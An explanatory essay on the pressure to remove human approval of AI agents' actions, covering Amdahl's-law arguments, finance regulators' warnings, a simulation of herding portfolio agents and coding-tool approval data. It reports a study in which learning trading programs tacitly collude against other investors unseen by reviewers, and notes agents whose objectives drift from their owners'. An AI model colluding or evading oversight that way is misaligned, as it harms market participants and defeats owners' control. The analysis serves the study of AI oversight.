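A person who must approve each action also becomes the slowest part of the process. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show how much this matters. If human review takes up a fraction h of the total time and everything else becomes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

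**1/(h + (1 − h)/k)**

If human approval takes up a fraction h of a task's original time, a faster agent can never speed up the whole task by more than a factor of 1/h. Suppose an agent takes eight minutes to write some code and a person takes two minutes to approve it. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 minutes to 2.8, and approval now accounts for 71% of it. As the agent gets faster, removing the reviewer saves the firm a larger share of the remaining time.

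Gwern also expects reviewers to become less useful. When chess players first teamed up with computers, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI system more intelligent, because it can choose what data to collect and how long to work on a problem. This is a weaker reason to remove human approval, since an agent can choose which documents to read without permission to spend money. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but thinks there will always be pressure for it.

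Amdahl's law measures how much time approval takes, but not what that time is worth. Removing a two-hour review from a mortgage application that takes a month would win few customers. The law also assumes that work stops while the person decides, but an agent waiting for an answer can often work on something else. Gwern attributes the Knight Capital loss partly to the cost of keeping people in a fast trading system, but having a second technician check the software installation would not have slowed any trades.

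*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. It starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, firms and states that keep people involved in decisions fall behind those that don't. People could gradually lose influence even if no AI system disobeyed an instruction. Speed is only one advantage driving this process, so slowing a market down would not stop it.

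The decline of manual review in online shops and small bond trades fits this account, because firms there removed people to save money even though they were not racing one another. But the argument is hard to test because it concerns change across a whole society over many years, so a bank that still employs loan officers today is weak evidence against it.

### The argument for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI needs to be a single agent with broad goals and instead describes a large collection of AI services. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Some services may be agents, but in a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler denies that agents are a "necessary engine of progress".

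The case for combining AI services instead of using one open-ended agent assumes that developers can get the capabilities they want this way, and that customers would gain little from handing everything to a single agent. Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow down automated research, because software can handle the technical steps while people concentrate on the systems that affect the outside world.

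Drexler and Gwern can both accept software that acts without human approval, but they differ on how much authority it needs. A market-making program responds in microseconds, too fast for a person to approve each trade, but its owner can still restrict it to certain securities, cap its positions and prevent it from borrowing money.

*Reframing Superintelligence* has aged less well in another respect. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises it for neglecting foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. One such model can now read a company's accounts, write a trading program and place an order. Its design doesn't confine it to one task, so its limits have to be set by the permissions its owner grants. The owner can widen those permissions whenever doing so is profitable, or forget to narrow them again, as Citigroup did with the threshold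 it raised in March 2020.

### Where finance uses agents

A language model that answered in one second would take at least 100,000 times as long as the typical winning margin in the London share races. Language models are therefore too slow to compete, as people are, and the winners are fast, specialised programs, as one would expect from Drexler's account. A language model can still help to write and test such a program beforehand, when an hour's delay for human review makes almost no difference.

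In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The speech cites a review by an industry standards body, but firms may not advertise their most profitable uses. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. Both claims can be true, because an agent that gathers company reports counts as agentic AI even if it never places an order.

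Individual investors also use AI mostly for help with decisions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to assist with portfolio decisions. Neither figure measures how many let the software trade. Breeden says shoppers have mainly used agents for recommendations and completed purchases themselves, although technology and payment companies are working to automate the purchase.

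When an agent manages a portfolio, the pressure to drop human approval comes from the number of changes it proposes. Suppose an adviser charges £10 to check a proposed change to a £20,000 portfolio. Four checks a year cost £40, or 0.2% of the portfolio. If the agent proposes a change on each of about 250 trading days, the checks cost £2,500, or 12.5%. There are this many checks because the platform chose to reconsider the portfolio every day. A long-term investor would lose little by waiting until the evening for most of these changes.

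The client could instead approve each change, at no cost to the platform. But with 250 requests a year, most of them harmless, the client would probably get into the habit of clicking "yes", as Citigroup's traders did with pop-ups.

### The Bank of England's concerns

Breeden told central bankers in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". She expected agents to transact for consumers and devise trading strategies at greater scale and speed. She also said the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Reuters reporter Seers (2026) called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

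Comparing the cost of review with the losses it prevents supports Breeden's point about approving everything, but does not justify removing all approval. Her examples were asking an agent to book a holiday or refill a fridge. Suppose an agent makes the wrong choice 2% of the time and its user would catch 80% of errors. Checking a £2,000 holiday prevents an average loss of £32 and takes five minutes, which costs £1.25 if the user's time is worth £15 an hour. Checking a £3 grocery item prevents an average loss of 4.8p, but 20 seconds of the user's time costs about 8p. The user would do better to approve the holiday and set a weekly limit for the groceries.

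Breeden's main worry about trading was that agents might react alike. If many sell on the same news, they could worsen a fall in prices, especially if their objectives have drifted from what their owners intended. Human approval at each firm would not reliably prevent this, because each sale could look sensible to the person approving it.

The Bank has been studying the problem through simulations. Breeden told Parliament in a letter that its tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June she said the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. The three institutions are observing agents based on language models in an artificial market.

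In the speech, Breeden asked whether markets might need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as an idea to explore and gave no threshold or timetable.

A switch that disconnected only AI agents could backfire by removing buyers. Suppose agents want to buy 600 shares and sell 100, while other investors want to buy 400 and sell 700. Disconnecting the agents would cut buy orders from 1,000 shares to 400, but sell orders only from 800 to 700. Halting all trading avoids this imbalance, as the Chicago exchange's five-second pause did in 2010, but it also stops investors who had nothing to do with the fault.

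Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more specific about the danger. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he explored two ways firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

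Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee had also examined that month what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. These are warnings about what could happen, and neither Hall's reported remarks nor Breeden's speech identifies a market crash that AI agents have caused.

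### A simulation of agents that sell together

Kohli built a computer model of the danger in wealth management. Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view of the market, adjusts the portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents are fixed rules rather than language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on studies of language models. Prices start from the daily returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' trades push them up or down.

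Half of the agents follow a volatility target, which means they hold fewer shares when prices swing more. Suppose a client normally keeps 60% of their money in shares and the portfolio's volatility target is 12%. If measured volatility doubles to 24%, the agent halves the holding to 30%. Three in ten agents also halve their client's exposure after a loss of more than 15%. Clients talk to their agents more often after large market moves, which adds to the trading at those times.

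Let F be the agents' net selling that the market has not yet absorbed, measured in days of normal trading volume, and σ a share's daily volatility. In the main version of the model, the agents push the price down by

**σ·√F**

With a volatility of 2%, selling a quarter of a normal day's volume lowers the price by 1%, and selling a full day's volume lowers it by 2%. The fall raises measured volatility, which can make other agents sell. Because the effect grows with the square root of the amount sold, each extra sale lowers the price by less than the last, and the selling did not spiral at the levels of adoption Kohli considered realistic.

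Market falls caused by the agents' trading could still be severe. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading alone pushed the index down by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. At 15% of the market, the figure was 2.16%. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as those with a traditional automated adviser that used the same market views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the two systems also differ in other ways, including how often they check risk. The ratio at 5% adoption is also imprecise, at 1.82 plus or minus 0.79.

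Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, and found that the danger was greatest in fast crashes. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, but made the low point of the 2008 crisis slightly shallower because they had sold early and begun buying again.

### Different models or different rules?

One might expect the problem to come from millions of clients relying on the same few AI models. Kohli calculated how many independent investors the agents' views amount to. Let H measure how concentrated the market for AI models is, from near 0 for many small providers to 1 for a single one. Let ρ be the share of the models' opinions that all providers have in common, and u the share that depends on the individual client. With a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent investors is

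**1/[(1 − u)·(ρ + (1 − ρ)·H)]**

One chatbot accounted for about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which gives an H of 0.66. With ρ at 0.48 and u at 0.4, millions of clients are equivalent to about two independent investors. Splitting the market among countless providers would raise the number only to about 3.5, because different models would still give similar answers.

This concentration did not increase market-wide selling in the simulation. An agent that sells one share usually buys another, so shared opinions mostly move money between companies. The whole market falls when agents cut their total holdings at the same time. In the simulation, automatic risk rules caused these cuts, so the remedies that worked were changes to those rules.

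| Change applied to all agents | Effect on the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Use ten equally popular AI providers | No measurable change |
| Add strong random noise to each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spread trades over five days | 24% smaller |
| Cap agents' combined trading when it becomes heavy | 35% smaller |
| Give agents different risk settings | 52% smaller |
| Combine the last three changes | 63% smaller |

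When used alone, the cap took effect on 14.6% of days. When combined with the other two changes, it took effect on only 0.7%, because they had already prevented most of the rush. The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Having more providers did reduce the damage when one of them failed. Faulty opinions from a provider with 80% of clients lowered the index by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for one of ten equal providers.

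The tested remedies did not include human approval. Requiring it might spread out sales because clients would respond at different times, but many would also open the app during a crash and approve their sales at the same time. Software can stagger the sales without their approval.

A platform may not want to spread its sales over five days while its rivals sell at once, because its clients could get lower prices for whatever they sell last. Kohli found that clients lose nothing, but applied each remedy to every agent, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if only one platform slowed its sales. Competition to sell first would be a slower version of the trading arms race, and a rule for all platforms could remove the incentive.

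A common cap would also require platforms to share information about their trading. Kohli proposes combining encrypted totals so that a regulator sees only the overall figure, with random noise added to protect clients. In the simulation with ten million clients, a cap based on this total worked as well as one based on exact data.

The results depend on a simplified market that leaves out traders who might profit by buying from the agents in a crash or by selling ahead of them, and that excludes bonds and small companies. Nobody yet has enough data on real agents' trading to check the percentages. The result about risk rules is more persuasive than any single number because the combined remedy reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

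### Speculators that learn not to compete

Another simulation supports Hall's warning about collusion. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied trading programs that learn by trial and error. The programs could not send each other messages and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits.

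Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at £10 is worth £10.50, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by 5p. If each buys 350 shares, the price rises to £10.35 and each earns £52.50. If each buys only 250, the price rises only to £10.25 and each earns £62.50. But if one buys 350 while the other buys 250, the larger buyer earns £70 and the smaller one £50. Each therefore has a reason to buy more, and competition should push both towards 350 shares.

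The programs avoided this in two ways. When other investors' random trading was limited, the programs could detect from the price whether a rival had traded heavily. They learned to respond by trading heavily themselves for a while, which made restraint more profitable for everyone.

When prices were noisier, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A program of this kind keeps a score for each action and updates it after every trade. Ignoring future profits, the rule is

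**new score = (1 − α)·old score + α·latest profit**

where α is the weight on the latest result. Suppose a large order has a score of £52.50, a small order has a score of £50, and α is 0.1. One unlucky loss of £500 cuts the large order's score to −£2.75. The program then switches to small orders and may never try a large one often enough to correct the mistake. If all the programs learn the same excessive caution, they all earn more than they would in a competitive market.

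Other investors lose in both cases, because prices reflect less of what the speculators know and large trades become more expensive. A person approving each order would see only a modest, profitable purchase. Laws against collusion usually require an agreement, and there is none here. The study used simple learning programs in an artificial market, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but not that AI funds are doing it.

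### Coding agents without a deadline

Developers are letting coding agents act without approval, even though no exchange or attacker sets a time limit. If an agent asks to run a command at 6 p.m., the command will usually be just as useful the next morning.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

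Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to supervising the tool. But part of the difference arises because someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing it and has less need to interrupt. People who dislike the tool may also have stopped using it before they became experienced, which would leave a more trusting group.

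Evidence from outside the company He and colleagues studied also suggests that experienced developers don't give up control. Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed another 99 for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). These developers valued agents but kept control of the design, planned the work and checked the results. The study is too small to show how common these habits are, and developers may overstate how careful they are. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, review became less thorough as the workload grew.

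### Is it speed, tedium or cost?

Tedium explains the pattern best. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands, whereas developers in a hurry would also have reason to skip the slow review of a whole plan. Anthropic's paid testers became less careful as a session went on, although their deadline had not changed.

The time spent answering questions matters more when one developer runs several agents. Suppose each agent asks a question once a minute and each answer takes ten seconds. Five agents take up 50 seconds of every minute, and a sixth leaves the developer no time for anything else. Gwern's bottleneck does occur here, but the volume of questions causes it. The developer could run fewer agents without missing any deadline, although an employer that expects more output might object.

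The cost of review is also a reason to drop approval for ordinary commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful command causes an average loss of £50 because developers can undo most changes, and a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's testers did. Approval then saves an average of about 0.7p per command, but the five seconds a developer spends reviewing it cost about 8p at £60 an hour.

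Pre-set limits can replace much of this approval. A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files an agent can change and which internet addresses it can reach. In *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84% in its own use. Anthropic has since made an automated check of risky actions the default in place of individual prompts. The company sells the tool and benefits if people find it less tiresome, but a sandbox also protects developers who would otherwise approve every request.

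A sandbox protects only what lies outside it, and only if the agent cannot get out. It also helps little when the task is to change something outside, such as releasing new software to customers or deleting old records. Suppose one release in 100 contains a fault that would cost £5,000, a reviewer catches half of these faults, and a five-minute review costs £5. Each review then prevents an average loss of £25, so the developer should still review each release before approving it, even after letting the agent run hundreds of commands alone.
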